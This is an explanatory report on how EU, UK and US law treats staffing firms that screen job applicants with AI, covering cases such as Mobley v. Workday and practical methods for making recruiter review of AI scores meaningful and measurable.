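Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. A staffing firm that screens applicants with AI will normally be a deployer. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell candidates that it uses the system in decisions about them.

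Neither article requires a person to look at every applicant. The Act requires two people to confirm some biometric identifications, but it has no comparable rule for recruitment. A staffing firm might therefore comply by having trained recruiters monitor the tool, read a sample of the rejected résumés and reverse any mistakes they find. The same firm could still breach article 22 of the GDPR over the résumés nobody read, even if lawyers had advised that the tool was "AI Act compliant".

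The wording on over-reliance is also weaker than it sounds, because reviewers can be aware that they tend to over-rely on the AI and still do it. A warning on the screen might satisfy the wording without changing many decisions.

### Vendor, staffing firm and client

Data protection law places most of the responsibility on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The companies may label themselves controller or processor in their contract, but what each one actually does counts for more.

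In temporary and permanent placement, the staffing firm usually collects the applications, keeps the database, picks the screening tool and decides whom to submit to the client, so it is almost certainly the data controller for its rejections. The client is responsible for what it does with the candidates it receives.

Responsibility is less clear in recruitment process outsourcing. Candidates apply to the client, and the staffing firm may be only the client's data processor, so the client is probably responsible for rejections made on its behalf, even if it has never seen the tool. If the staffing firm chooses the tool and the cut-off, or copies applicants' details into its own database for other clients, it may also be a controller.

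The vendor is often a processor, but it can become a controller if it starts using applicants' data for its own purposes, such as improving a product it sells to others. In an October 2026 call for evidence about AI agents, the ICO asked organisations to interpret "controller" broadly. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that, in the ICO's view, whoever sets an agent's permissions and access controls may take on a controller's responsibilities.

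The ICO also wants organisations to assess the whole workflow, since human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions won't necessarily be meaningful. A recruiter who phones 15 candidates after the tool has removed 285 provides input at one such point. The ICO was writing about AI agents, not staffing firms specifically, but some tools that firms like Adecco now use are agents.

In guidance published on 7 October 2026, the AEPD stated that a Spanish company remains responsible for using a tool even if its corporate group developed it centrally. Saying that the group reviews the system periodically isn't enough, because audits must be documented and verifiable. This matters for international staffing groups whose national companies share one screening tool.

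The AI Act assigns separate duties to providers and deployers. The vendor is normally the provider and the staffing firm the deployer, but a firm that builds its own tool is both. A firm that puts its own name on a vendor's system also takes on the provider's duties, unless a contract allocates them differently.

A rejected applicant is unlikely to know any of this. If she answered an agency's advertisement for an unnamed employer, she can't ask the client, which has no record of her, and she may never have heard of the vendor. She can contact only the agency, so it needs to be able to find her score and have someone reconsider it.

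## Who is liable under US law when a staffing firm's screening discriminates?

In the US, an applicant rejected because of a discriminatory screening tool may have a claim against the staffing firm, the software vendor, the client, or several of them. A recruiter's involvement in the decision matters less than under the UK test. Federal discrimination law covers both the firm's reason for rejecting the applicant and any adverse impact its process had on a protected group, even if a person approved every rejection.

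### Failing to submit someone can be unlawful

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate federal laws cover age and disability. Most of Title VII is about employers, but under a separate rule, employment agencies may not "fail or refuse to refer" anyone on those grounds. Submitting a candidate to a client is a referral, so a staffing firm breaks the law if it leaves a woman off the list because she is a woman, even though the client never hears of her.

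Following a client's wishes is rarely a defence for a staffing firm. If a warehouse manager asks for men only and the recruiter turns that into a search filter, the staffing firm and the client can both be liable.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) distinguishes employment agencies, which find workers and are liable for their referrals, from employers and employers' agents, who are liable for hiring, pay and dismissal. A staffing firm can belong to both groups. In permanent placement, it is an employment agency. In temporary staffing, it also employs the worker, so a rejection may be a refusal to hire as well as a refusal to refer. In recruitment process outsourcing, it rejects people on the client's behalf and could be liable as the client's agent, though this is an inference because the order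 concerned a software company.

According to the American Staffing Association, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) filed at least ten hiring discrimination suits against staffing agencies in fiscal year 2022.

### Mobley v. Workday

The order comes from the best-known American case about AI screening. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none of them. One rejection allegedly arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he says, matched those of the contract work he was already doing there. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

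In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated to it the job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. Workday had argued that it only sells software and that discrimination law doesn't cover it. She also found that Mobley hadn't sufficiently alleged that Workday was an employment agency, because he hadn't shown that it finds workers for employers. To test Workday's position, she had asked about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out every graduate of a historically Black college, when the employers buying it don't know what it does. Without liability for agents, it appeared that nobody would be liable for that intentional discrimination.

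The theory doesn't cover software that only applies an employer's own criteria. Lin compared such software to a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by age. If a staffing firm sets a 20-mile limit that has an adverse impact, the vendor can probably say that it only ran the filter, and the firm will have to defend the limit.

The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* reports that Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those based on adverse impact. In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. Workday had argued that nobody belonged in the group because its software doesn't recommend or screen out anyone. Lin answered that software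 can take part in the decision without automatically rejecting people. An applicant qualifies if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened her with a result other than a recommendation (a "low" match score could be enough), and either the employer received that result or the software rejected her outright.

This reasoning weakens the position of staffing firms that describe their process as "AI recommends; recruiters decide". Lin also said that applicants who want a court order to stop the practice need not prove they would have got the job. Their injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Applicants who want damages may have to show more.

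The order set a low standard, and its only effect was to let people learn of the case and join, which more than 15,000 did. In March 2026, according to HR Dive, Lin held that job applicants can bring adverse impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, sums up that order as "not much, carry on" because many courts had already ruled the same way. But the federal appeals courts in Atlanta and Chicago ruled the opposite way in 2016 and 2019, so an older applicant's rights may depend on where she sues. Morse (2026) reports in *Workday Can't Get Quick Appeal In AI Bias Suit* that Lin refused Workday's request to appeal the question immediately.

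In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, they allege that rejection rates for Black applicants were more than 18 standard deviations from what chance would produce, and rates for women more than 15.

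Those figures are in standard deviations, which measure how unlikely a gap is to be due to chance, not how large it is. If a tool passed 30% of a million men and 29% of a million women, the gap of one percentage point would be about 15 standard deviations. The plaintiffs also point out that many rejections arrived at night or on weekends. This suggests automation but doesn't prove it, since a recruiter can reject someone in the afternoon and the system can send the email later.

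In two filings on 10 November, Workday opposed the new classes and asked Lin to break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argued that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. If the AI made no difference, it can't have caused the disparity. But people who join such a suit have mostly been rejected everywhere, so their experiences are a poor measure of whether a feature lowered their chances.

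Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate. A win for Workday wouldn't necessarily help staffing firms, because Workday argues that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject. That argument would give applicants a reason to sue the recruiters' employers instead.

### When the final numbers are equal

A staffing firm might hope that a careful recruiter will make up for a biased tool. Suppose 200 men and 160 women apply for several openings at one client.

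| Step | Men | Women | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool passes | 60 of 200 (30%) | 36 of 160 (22.5%) | 0.75 |
| Recruiter approves, out of those passed | 30 of 60 (50%) | 24 of 36 (67%) | 1.33 |
| Approved, out of all applicants | 30 of 200 (15%) | 24 of 160 (15%) | 1.00 |

Under the four-fifths guideline, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. The tool's ratio of 0.75 is below that threshold. After the recruiter's review, men and women have been selected at equal rates overall.

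The Supreme Court considered a similar situation in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut required employees to pass a written test before it would consider them for promotion to supervisor. About 54% of the Black candidates passed, compared with about 80% of the White candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of the White ones, and argued that these overall results defeated the discrimination claim. The Court rejected that argument by five votes to four, because Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, and promoting other Black employees did nothing for those the test had excluded. The dissenters thought that a claim based on group statistics should depend on the group's overall results.

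In the example, 48 women would have passed if the tool had treated them as it treated men, but only 36 did. The recruiter then approved a larger share of those 36, which did not help the other 12.

At her own step, the recruiter approved men at only 75% of the rate for women. If the tool held women to a higher standard, the women who got through were probably stronger, and her choices may reflect that. Her approval rates would then be a sign that the tool was too strict with women. But if she approved more women to balance the totals, she intentionally discriminated against men. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that members of majority groups don't face a higher burden of proof, so a firm that corrects a biased tool this way could face claims from both women and men.

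The twelve women might still lose. *Teal* concerned an employer's pass-or-fail test, so a court would have to extend it to an agency's referrals. The gap in the example is only about 1.6 standard deviations, and courts often look for two or more. The same result on a second job order of the same size would bring the combined gap to about 2.3. Even then, the firm could defend the tool by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business, unless the applicants could point to an equally good alternative with less impact. That defence is easier to make for a test like the one Hoffman and colleagues studied than for a fit score based on text similarity.

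Review could make more difference if it came before the cut-off. If the recruiter considered all 360 applicants before anyone was rejected, with the score as one piece of information among several, the tool would no longer eliminate applicants on its own, as the test in *Teal* did. An applicant who could separate the score's effect from the rest of the decision could still challenge the score, and studies of over-reliance suggest that the effect might be large. But the firm would have a much better argument that 15% and 15% are the relevant figures.

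### The Eightfold suit

In January 2026 two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold, a company that sells AI hiring software, in a California state court. Their main claim is that Eightfold gathers information about applicants and turns it into scores for employers, and that these scores are "consumer reports" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law that covers credit files and background checks. This claim didn't require them to allege discrimination.

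If they are right, users of such scores have duties too. An employer that obtains a consumer report for hiring must first tell the applicant in a separate document and get written permission. Before it rejects someone based "in whole or in part" on the report, it must give her a copy and a summary of her rights, so she can dispute mistakes. Human review wouldn't remove this duty, because a recruiter who weighs the score with other factors is still relying on it in part.

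A staffing firm whose tool drops 285 of 300 applicants could have to send 285 notices on one job order. Wilful violations carry damages of $100 to $1,000 per person even without proof of harm, or $28,500 to $285,000 for all 285. The Act excludes some of what employment agencies tell prospective employers about a candidate, if the candidate consents. That exclusion could cover a recruiter's notes to a client, but it wouldn't obviously cover a score that a vendor sends to the agency.

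The main question is whether a vendor "assembles or evaluates" information for others or only supplies software that a firm uses to read its own applications. Eightfold's argument that it only supplies software would be weaker if, as the plaintiffs allege, it adds data from other sources. A tool that scores only the résumé an applicant submitted looks less like a credit bureau.

### Federal agencies have stepped back

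On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using adverse impact theory when they enforce civil rights law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The American Staffing Association's guide says the order concerns "disparate treatment", but that term means intentional discrimination, which the agencies still pursue. The EEOC had supported Mobley in court, citing its guidance on algorithms and adverse impact, and has since deleted that guidance.

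An executive order can't repeal Title VII, though, and private plaintiffs can still sue. *How Employers Should Reshape AI Use As Laws Evolve* (Lockinger and Matsuo, 2025) warns employers not to treat the change as a safe harbour. It doesn't protect a firm whose tool rejects everyone over a set age, since that is intentional discrimination. Firms whose tools discriminate in subtler ways now face less risk of action by federal agencies and more risk of class actions or action by states.

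### What state and city rules make of human review

Human discretion matters most under New York City's Local Law 144, which covers employment agencies as well as employers but applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces discretionary decisions. Under the city's narrow interpretation, a tool does so only if the firm relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. A firm that uses a covered tool must have an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

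The law may therefore not cover the tool if a recruiter reads every application and treats the score as a minor factor. If she reads only the 15 applications that passed, the firm has relied on the score alone to reject the other 285, and the law seems to apply. Firms largely judge for themselves how much weight they give a score, and Wilson and colleagues found that people follow recommendations even when they claim to think little of them.

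The audit compares results by race and sex but not by age or disability, and the law sets no minimum ratio that a tool must reach. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day, but cites a December 2025 state comptroller's audit critical of the city's enforcement.

California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, cover tools that help a person decide as well as tools that decide by themselves, so adding a recruiter doesn't exempt a firm. Firms must keep the relevant records for four years, and vendors can be liable as agents. The regulations also make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant when someone brings or defends a discrimination claim. This gives firms a good reason to test, but it is a little less strict than the mandatory testing Lockinger and Matsuo describe.

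California's privacy agency has separate rules, which apply to hiring decisions from January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the result, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This is close to the UK test, and approving 285 rejections with a single click would fail it. California does not require a human decision in every case. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have barred employers from relying solely on such tools, because he considered it too broad.

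An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect in January 2026. The American Staffing Association tells its members that the amendment requires notice when an employer uses AI for employment decisions, prohibits the use of zip codes, and forbids AI uses that subject employees to discrimination. This summary overstates the zip code rule, which bans them only as a proxy for a protected group. An ordinary distance limit for a warehouse job is probably still allowed, though it could have an adverse impact in a segregated city. A firm that follows the association's general advice on human judgement and bias audits still has to give notice.

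Colorado's law has changed more than once. The association's guide gave its starting date as 1 January 2026, and a few months later Lockinger and Matsuo gave 30 June. The version they describe required reasonable care to prevent discrimination, a documented risk programme and impact assessments. The state appears to have replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, due to start in January 2027, that relies mainly on notices and lets people correct their data and ask for human reconsideration after an adverse decision. If the new law works this way, a Colorado applicant's right to a human reviewer will resemble the British right to human intervention. Firms should check the final text before building a process around it.

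A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 forbids using AI with intent to discriminate, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 2026, instead bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to Mills. That defence was already unlikely to succeed in any state.

### What a contract can shift

A staffing firm normally has one contract with the vendor and another with the client. Lockinger and Matsuo recommend that contracts with vendors cover audit rights, cooperation and indemnities (promises to pay for the other side's losses). They also suggest asking how the vendor trained its model and tested it for fairness.

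An indemnity clause in the vendor's contract doesn't change whom an applicant can sue, because the applicant never signed that contract. A staffing firm that loses in court has to pay the applicant first and then try to recover the money from the vendor.

How much the staffing firm can recover from its software vendor depends on the terms of their contract. Suppose a claim costs the firm $500,000 and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees of $60,000. The firm bears the other $440,000, even if the software clearly caused the discrimination. A bankrupt vendor pays nothing. A court may also refuse to enforce an indemnity for discrimination that the firm itself intended.

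The client may want an indemnity from the staffing firm too, arguing that it never saw the rejected applicants. That is reasonable if the firm chose the tool and the cut-off. If the adverse impact came from a requirement in the client's job order, the firm has a good case for asking the client to pay. Either way, Judge Lin's 2024 order repeats an established rule that employers can't escape liability by delegating hiring, so a client that outsources screening should want to see the pass rates.

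Access to data may matter more than the indemnity. In *Mobley*, Workday argued that its customer contracts barred it from looking at applicants' data, although the contracts made an exception for court orders. A staffing firm that has a similar contract, or that sends applicants to an outside platform, could find that neither it nor the vendor has ever compared pass rates by group. The contract should specify who keeps the scores, for how long, and who may test them.

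The firm also needs its own record of what its recruiters did. Lockinger and Matsuo advise linking each AI result to the human decision that followed and recording the reasons for overrides. In *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI*, Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy (2026) discuss two recent cases in which employers defeated discrimination claims without a court deciding whether they had used AI. They add that such cases can still raise questions about what the screening involved. A staffing firm that says a recruiter reviewed every candidate will struggle to defend that claim if its logs show that she opened only 15 résumés.

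## How should a staffing firm organise the review?

Nobody seems to have tested a complete review procedure in a staffing firm, so a firm has to assemble its own from separate steps. The evidence for these steps ranges from field experiments (for asking candidates about the work) to little more than common sense (for writing down reasons).

### Agree the criteria, then read without the score

The recruiter and the client should first list the job's requirements separately from the client's preferences and give a reason for each requirement. The University of Michigan's *Resume Screening*, guidance for the university's hiring staff, calls for consistent, job-relevant criteria based on the approved job description. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends starting with a structured request that lists its unresolved ambiguities. For a recruiter, that could mean asking the client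 whether "warehouse experience" includes work in a supermarket stockroom. If she doesn't ask, the answer will depend on how the software interprets the phrase. One recruiter whom Surati and colleagues interviewed uses Gemini to turn a conversation with the hiring manager into interview questions and scoring rubrics, and says his team doesn't have to change them much.

Agreeing the criteria with the client takes one phone call, and every later judgment depends on them. This is the only argument for the step, since no experiment seems to have compared agreed criteria with AI-drafted ones. Before any rejections go out, it also helps to count how many applicants each requirement removes by itself. If a 20-mile limit alone removes 90 people, the recruiter can ask the client whether they really meant it.

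She then reads each résumé and records yes, no or maybe before she sees the fit score. When she reviews candidates the tool passed, she already knows its decision, but the firm can still hide the scores and shuffle the order. The evidence for this step comes from outside hiring. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of user reviews influenced people more when they saw the summaries before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often didn't change their opinion. But the pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gave the AI's recommendation almost as much weight as their own judgment, even though they had made their own assessment first. They seemed to rely on it more under time pressure.

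The recruiter's first judgment shouldn't automatically override the AI's, since experienced screeners working from résumés did worse than the algorithm in Cowgill's experiment. It is also useful for measuring how much recruiters rely on the AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that agreement with an AI doesn't distinguish people who followed it from people who would have given the same answer anyway. Researchers therefore use the "switch fraction", how often people switch from their initial answer to the AI's. A firm can calculate it only if its recruiters record an initial answer.

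### Show the evidence, then phone the candidate

Next, the recruiter should see each criterion beside the résumé passage that supports it. Some products already do this. Brandon Hall Group's *Gem Brings AI-Powered Intelligence* describes a demonstration in which hovering over a match score showed how the candidate met each requirement and highlighted the text the AI had relied on.

The best support for this step is an experiment on fact-checking. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people whether to rely on an AI's verdict about a claim or do more research. Participants could open the documents behind the verdict, and they overwhelmingly named those documents as their most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when the AI also supplied a fluent explanation. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite,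 people clicked on links to sources only 22% to 28% of the time. The passage should therefore be on the same screen as the criterion, not behind a link.

Showing reviewers a row of green ticks is a poor substitute for showing them the relevant résumé passage. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications. When the two verdicts agreed, people followed the AI more, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. Five ticks from one language model reading one résumé could easily have the same effect on reviewers.

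Highlighting also covers only what the software found. If the parser skipped a column, nothing in it is highlighted, so the recruiter should check the original document whenever a criterion is empty. She can't assume someone else will. One of Surati and colleagues' interviewees, who puts AI interview summaries in candidates' files, said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to go back to the transcript.

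The evidence is strongest for the phone call, because recruiters at micro1 chose better finalists once they had evidence of skill from outside the résumé. Reading the résumé alone also lets false claims through. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes a small simulation of 180 runs in which a human checkpoint reduced invented résumé content but didn't remove every subtle case. On the phone, the recruiter can ask how the candidate did the work, whether the pay and hours suit her, and whether another agency has already submitted her to this client. For remote jobs, where impostors are a growing worry, the firm can call by video and check an identity document.

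Every candidate who reaches this stage should get the same questions and the same identity check. Some recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed treated bold type or a perfect match with the job description as a "yellow flag". If only flagged candidates face hard questions, the recruiter's suspicion puts the honest ones at a disadvantage.

### Reasons on record, and sometimes a second reader

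The recruiter should record a reason for each submission and each override. The ICO's draft *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, which the regulator is revising because of the 2025 Act, says that recording overrides helps an employer evaluate both the system and its reviewers. It also warns that reviewers can introduce their own bias.

A useful reason names a criterion and the evidence for it, such as "two years on a reach truck, confirmed by phone; the parser missed this job". Nobody can check "good fit" later. There seems to be no evidence that writing reasons improves recruiters' decisions. But in the study by Hoffman and colleagues, managers made worse hires the more often they went against the test. A firm can't find out whether its own recruiters do the same unless it knows which candidates they overrode the tool for and why.

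For costly placements, a second person should approve the candidate. The Advance Group's *The Four-Step Staffing Advantage* describes a staffing firm that does this for all its placements in manufacturing and other labour-intensive work. An AI "virtual recruiter" phones applicants as soon as they apply and asks the prescreening questions. A staffing coordinator then checks the answers and the applicant's availability, and a recruiter holds a behavioural interview. Finally, the client specialist who manages the account approves the candidate or sends them back to the recruiting team.

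This is a clear example of how to divide the work, but the firm has published little evidence that it succeeds. The Advance Group's *Why a Dedicated Client Specialist Improves Your Staffing Experience* claims retention improvements of "up to 36%" without saying what the comparison is or how many clients came near that figure. The specialist also comes last, so never sees anyone screened out at the first step. The Advance Group's own *What AI Can (and Can’t) Do for Hiring* warns that automated hiring may filter out people with gaps for caregiving or illness too early.

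The specialist's advantage is that she knows the client and the recruiter may not. A second reader who only rereads the recruiter's notes has no new information and will probably agree. But the specialist also judges "cultural fit", and an account manager who wants to keep a client happy may act on the client's prejudices as well as its needs, so the specialist's rejections need written reasons too.

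### Sampling the screened-out pile

In the earlier worked example, the tool screened out 249 people, six of them suitable. Suppose the recruiter reads a random 50 of the 249. The chance that her sample contains none of the six is

(199/249) × (198/248) × (197/247) × (196/246) × (195/245) × (194/244) ≈ 0.26

So even if she never made a mistake, five hours of reading would turn up nobody suitable about one time in four. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the six, she would need to read 97 résumés.

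Finding no suitable candidates in the sample is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a share *m* of the pile is suitable, the chance of finding none in 50 is roughly (1 − *m*)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when *m* is just under 6%. An empty sample therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that less than about 6% of the pile is suitable. That could still be about 15 of the 249 people. Since the tool passed 24 suitable candidates, it could have rejected more than a third of all the suitable applicants without any appearing in the sample.

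Pooling samples from similar job orders solves most of this problem. If the recruiter reads ten randomly chosen rejected résumés from each of 40 orders, she spends an hour on each order and the firm gets a sample of 400. If ten of the 400 are suitable, the true miss rate is probably between 1% and 5%. The average could hide one kind of job where the tool fails badly, so the firm should also break the results down by job type.

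Most of the rejected candidates the recruiter likes will still be unsuitable, so she should phone them before the firm counts them as people the tool wrongly rejected. She may also reject nearly everyone because she knows the tool did. The firm can make this less likely by mixing in a few résumés the tool passed and removing all the scores.

A random sample of rejected résumés lets the firm estimate how often the tool misses qualified candidates, but it's a slow way to find them. Recruiters will find them faster by checking résumés just below the cut-off, or people who repeatedly fall below it for jobs that match their experience. The firm should keep the results of these targeted checks separate from the random sample, because résumés chosen for looking promising will exaggerate the miss rate.

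In *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, the ICO expects organisations to write down their sampling method, sample size, accuracy target and error tolerance. Deciding these in advance is sensible because almost any miss rate can seem acceptable afterwards. For example, a firm might decide to lower the cut-off and reread the most recent rejections if more than 3% of a pooled sample is suitable.

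### West Monroe's parallel test

In a parallel test, people and the tool select separately from the same candidates, and the firm compares the two lists. West Monroe ran a test of this kind for six months, comparing Gem's AI tool with its own manual selection, although that tool finds potential candidates instead of screening applicants.

McGlauflin (2025), in *Why one consulting firm is taking a more analog approach*, reported that West Monroe received more than 500 applications for a general counsel opening, fewer than 5% of them "even remotely qualified". Tanya Moore, the chief people officer, said the firm didn't trust AI to pick the ten people worth talking to. It relied on search and on knockout questions, such as whether a candidate had experience as a board secretary, and accepted that this took its recruiters longer.

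IT Brew has since described the test. For six months, Moore and the recruiting team compared the candidates chosen by Gem's sourcing bot with those they selected manually. The bot left out candidates the human reviewers preferred, so West Monroe worked with Gem to adjust the algorithm to its standards. West Monroe now runs similar tests twice a year.

IT Brew doesn't report how many candidates the bot missed or whether the people hired after the adjustment did better. The adjustment also assumed that the reviewers were right. In Cowgill's experiment, the gains came from candidates human screeners would have rejected, so a firm that tuned the algorithm to match its screeners would have lost those gains.

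A staffing firm can avoid this by testing the candidates on whom the tool and the recruiter disagree. Suppose each picks 15 people from the same 300, and nine names are on both lists. Someone phones the 12 people who are on only one list, without knowing who chose them, and asks them all the same questions. If most of the recruiter's six turn out to be suitable and most of the tool's six don't, the firm has a reason to change the tool. If the reverse is true, the recruiter can learn from the tool's choices. The test can't find suitable people whom both of them missed.

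A firm should repeat the test whenever its supplier changes the underlying model. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models in hiring, found that the same numerical score means different things in different models. A cut-off of 70 may therefore become stricter or looser when the model changes. The audit also found that a model can change a résumé's score without changing its shortlist recommendation, so the firm should compare the shortlists as well as the scores.

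### Telling a working review from a formality

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), error detection depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. A recruiter with 200 candidates to approve by noon fails the second condition, however skilled she is. *Human review* recommends manageable caseloads, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding the system should not harm a reviewer's career when there is a throughput target. A firm that pays its recruiters per submission should expect few of them to stop and disagree with the tool.

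The override rate is the easiest measure to collect, but it is probably also the easiest to misread, because neither a low rate nor a high one shows that reviewers are catching the AI's mistakes. One of Surati and colleagues' interviewees said she could "almost blindly" move forward the 15% of candidates her AI agent had approved. Her override rate would be near zero, but so would a careful recruiter's if the tool were excellent. Mishra and colleagues' participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases, and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those overrides (20.8% of all cases). Participants who saw only the AI's verdict overrode it 35% of the time and made the correct decision 62% of the time. Those who also saw the separate verdicts and explanations overrode it 26% of the time and were correct 67% of the time. This second group did better by agreeing with the AI more often, but was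 no better at spotting its mistakes. The AI alone would have been right 75% of the time.

The time spent on each decision can reveal that recruiters aren't really reviewing candidates. If the log shows 285 rejections in four minutes, nobody read the résumés. A longer time doesn't prove that a recruiter read the résumé, because she may have left the page open while she took a call. In a study by Mishra and colleagues, software made participants look at each car for at least 20 seconds, but they still caught only a minority of the AI's errors.

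A firm can directly measure whether recruiters notice mistakes by planting errors. It gives a few strong résumés low scores and a few weak ones high scores, then counts how many the recruiter catches. *Human review* lists a version of this as an option, called "mystery shopping". The results will overstate how many errors recruiters catch if the planted errors are more obvious than the tool's real ones or if recruiters know they are being tested. Small tests are also imprecise. A recruiter who catches eight out of ten errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The firm should use invented résumés and must remove them before anything goes to a client.

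Agreement between two recruiters who judge the same résumés separately can look better than it is when both reject nearly everyone. Suppose each reads the same 50 screened-out résumés and likes five, and two people are on both lists. They agree on 44 of the 50, or 88%. But two recruiters who each picked five at random would agree on 82% on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

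Kappa here is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A higher kappa would show that the recruiters apply the same standard, though that standard may be mistaken.

Selection rates by group can reveal a pattern that no single decision shows. The firm should calculate them separately for the tool and for the recruiter, since a combined rate can hide the effect of either one. A single job order usually has too few candidates for the rates to be informative, and equal rates don't show that the right people in each group were selected.

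Of these measures, only clients' reasons for rejecting candidates come from outside the firm. If a client turns down three people for lacking something that wasn't in the job order, the criteria need changing. But clients often give polite or vague reasons, and "not the right fit" can conceal discrimination. They also give reasons only for candidates the firm submitted.

### Forty warehouse workers or one specialist

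For high-volume temporary work, the firm can't carry out the full procedure for every candidate and mostly doesn't need to. The recruiter agrees a few requirements with the client, such as a licence and a shift, and confirms them with every worker before submission. An AI agent can ask the questions, but a person should check the licence. The firm can limit second reviews and reading résumés without the AI score to a random one in ten candidates, but every candidate should get a second review for jobs where a mistake could injure someone.

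Sampling works better here than in office jobs because more of the rejected applicants are suitable. In the earlier warehouse example, the tool screened out 165 people, of whom 30 could do the work. A random sample of 20 would include at least one of those 30 about 99% of the time. At a minute per person, checking the sample would take 20 minutes, and the firm can add up the results each week. There are also enough applicants to compare selection rates by group every month or so.

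For a specialist job with 40 applicants, the recruiter should read all of the résumés, preferably before looking at any scores. Automated scoring is particularly likely to undervalue an unusual career. The staffing firm KORE1 says it scores candidates on skills, experience and seniority, industry context and the sequence of their job titles. An engineer who spent three years running her own company might score badly on job titles and still be the best person for the job. KORE1 also points out that a résumé doesn't show what someone built or how large the team was, and that the recruiter has to find this out before submission. The call is a good time to ask about both.

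The second reviewer for a specialist job should know the field. She should get the résumé and the call notes without the recruiter's recommendation, and form her own view before comparing it with the recruiter's. Fifteen minutes of her time costs very little next to a $24,000 fee, but it would use up much of what the firm earns on a temporary worker who stays a week.

### What to tell clients and candidates

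The firm should tell the client how it screened the candidates. In the main example, the note with the submission could read: "300 people applied. Software scored them all and set 249 aside. A recruiter read ten of the remaining 51 and ten of the 249, and spoke to the five people we are sending you." A promise that a human reviews every candidate would be less informative, and untrue. The firm can also name the requirement that removed the most people, since the client may be willing to relax it. In return, the firm should ask the client for a specific reason for each rejection and, later, whether the person hired stayed.

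Candidates need to know that software may reject them and how to object. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) states that an application that scores below a set threshold "may be rejected before a human recruiter can review it". A staffing firm could use similar wording and also state what information the tool uses and what criteria it applies.

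Candidates need to know the screening criteria to appeal a rejection effectively. The ICO's draft recruitment guidance gives the example of an employer that receives 20,000 applications and screens them with software that is 99.9% accurate, which probably rejects 20 suitable people. (This assumes that every error is a rejection of a suitable candidate.) If the employer tells applicants that the software rejects only those who don't meet the stated criteria, a rejected applicant who does meet them knows there was a mistake and can ask a person to review the decision. The ICO also wants employers to count these challenges and correct errors before the applicant has lost the chance of the job. A low count may mean only that candidates didn't know they could challenge a decision.

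Offering a review may also help the firm's reputation. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies in which a manager's review after an AI rejection improved applicants' reactions to the organisation. The studies didn't show that the reviewed decisions were more accurate, so a review could improve applicants' reactions without correcting any errors. The firm should therefore track how many appeals change the outcome.

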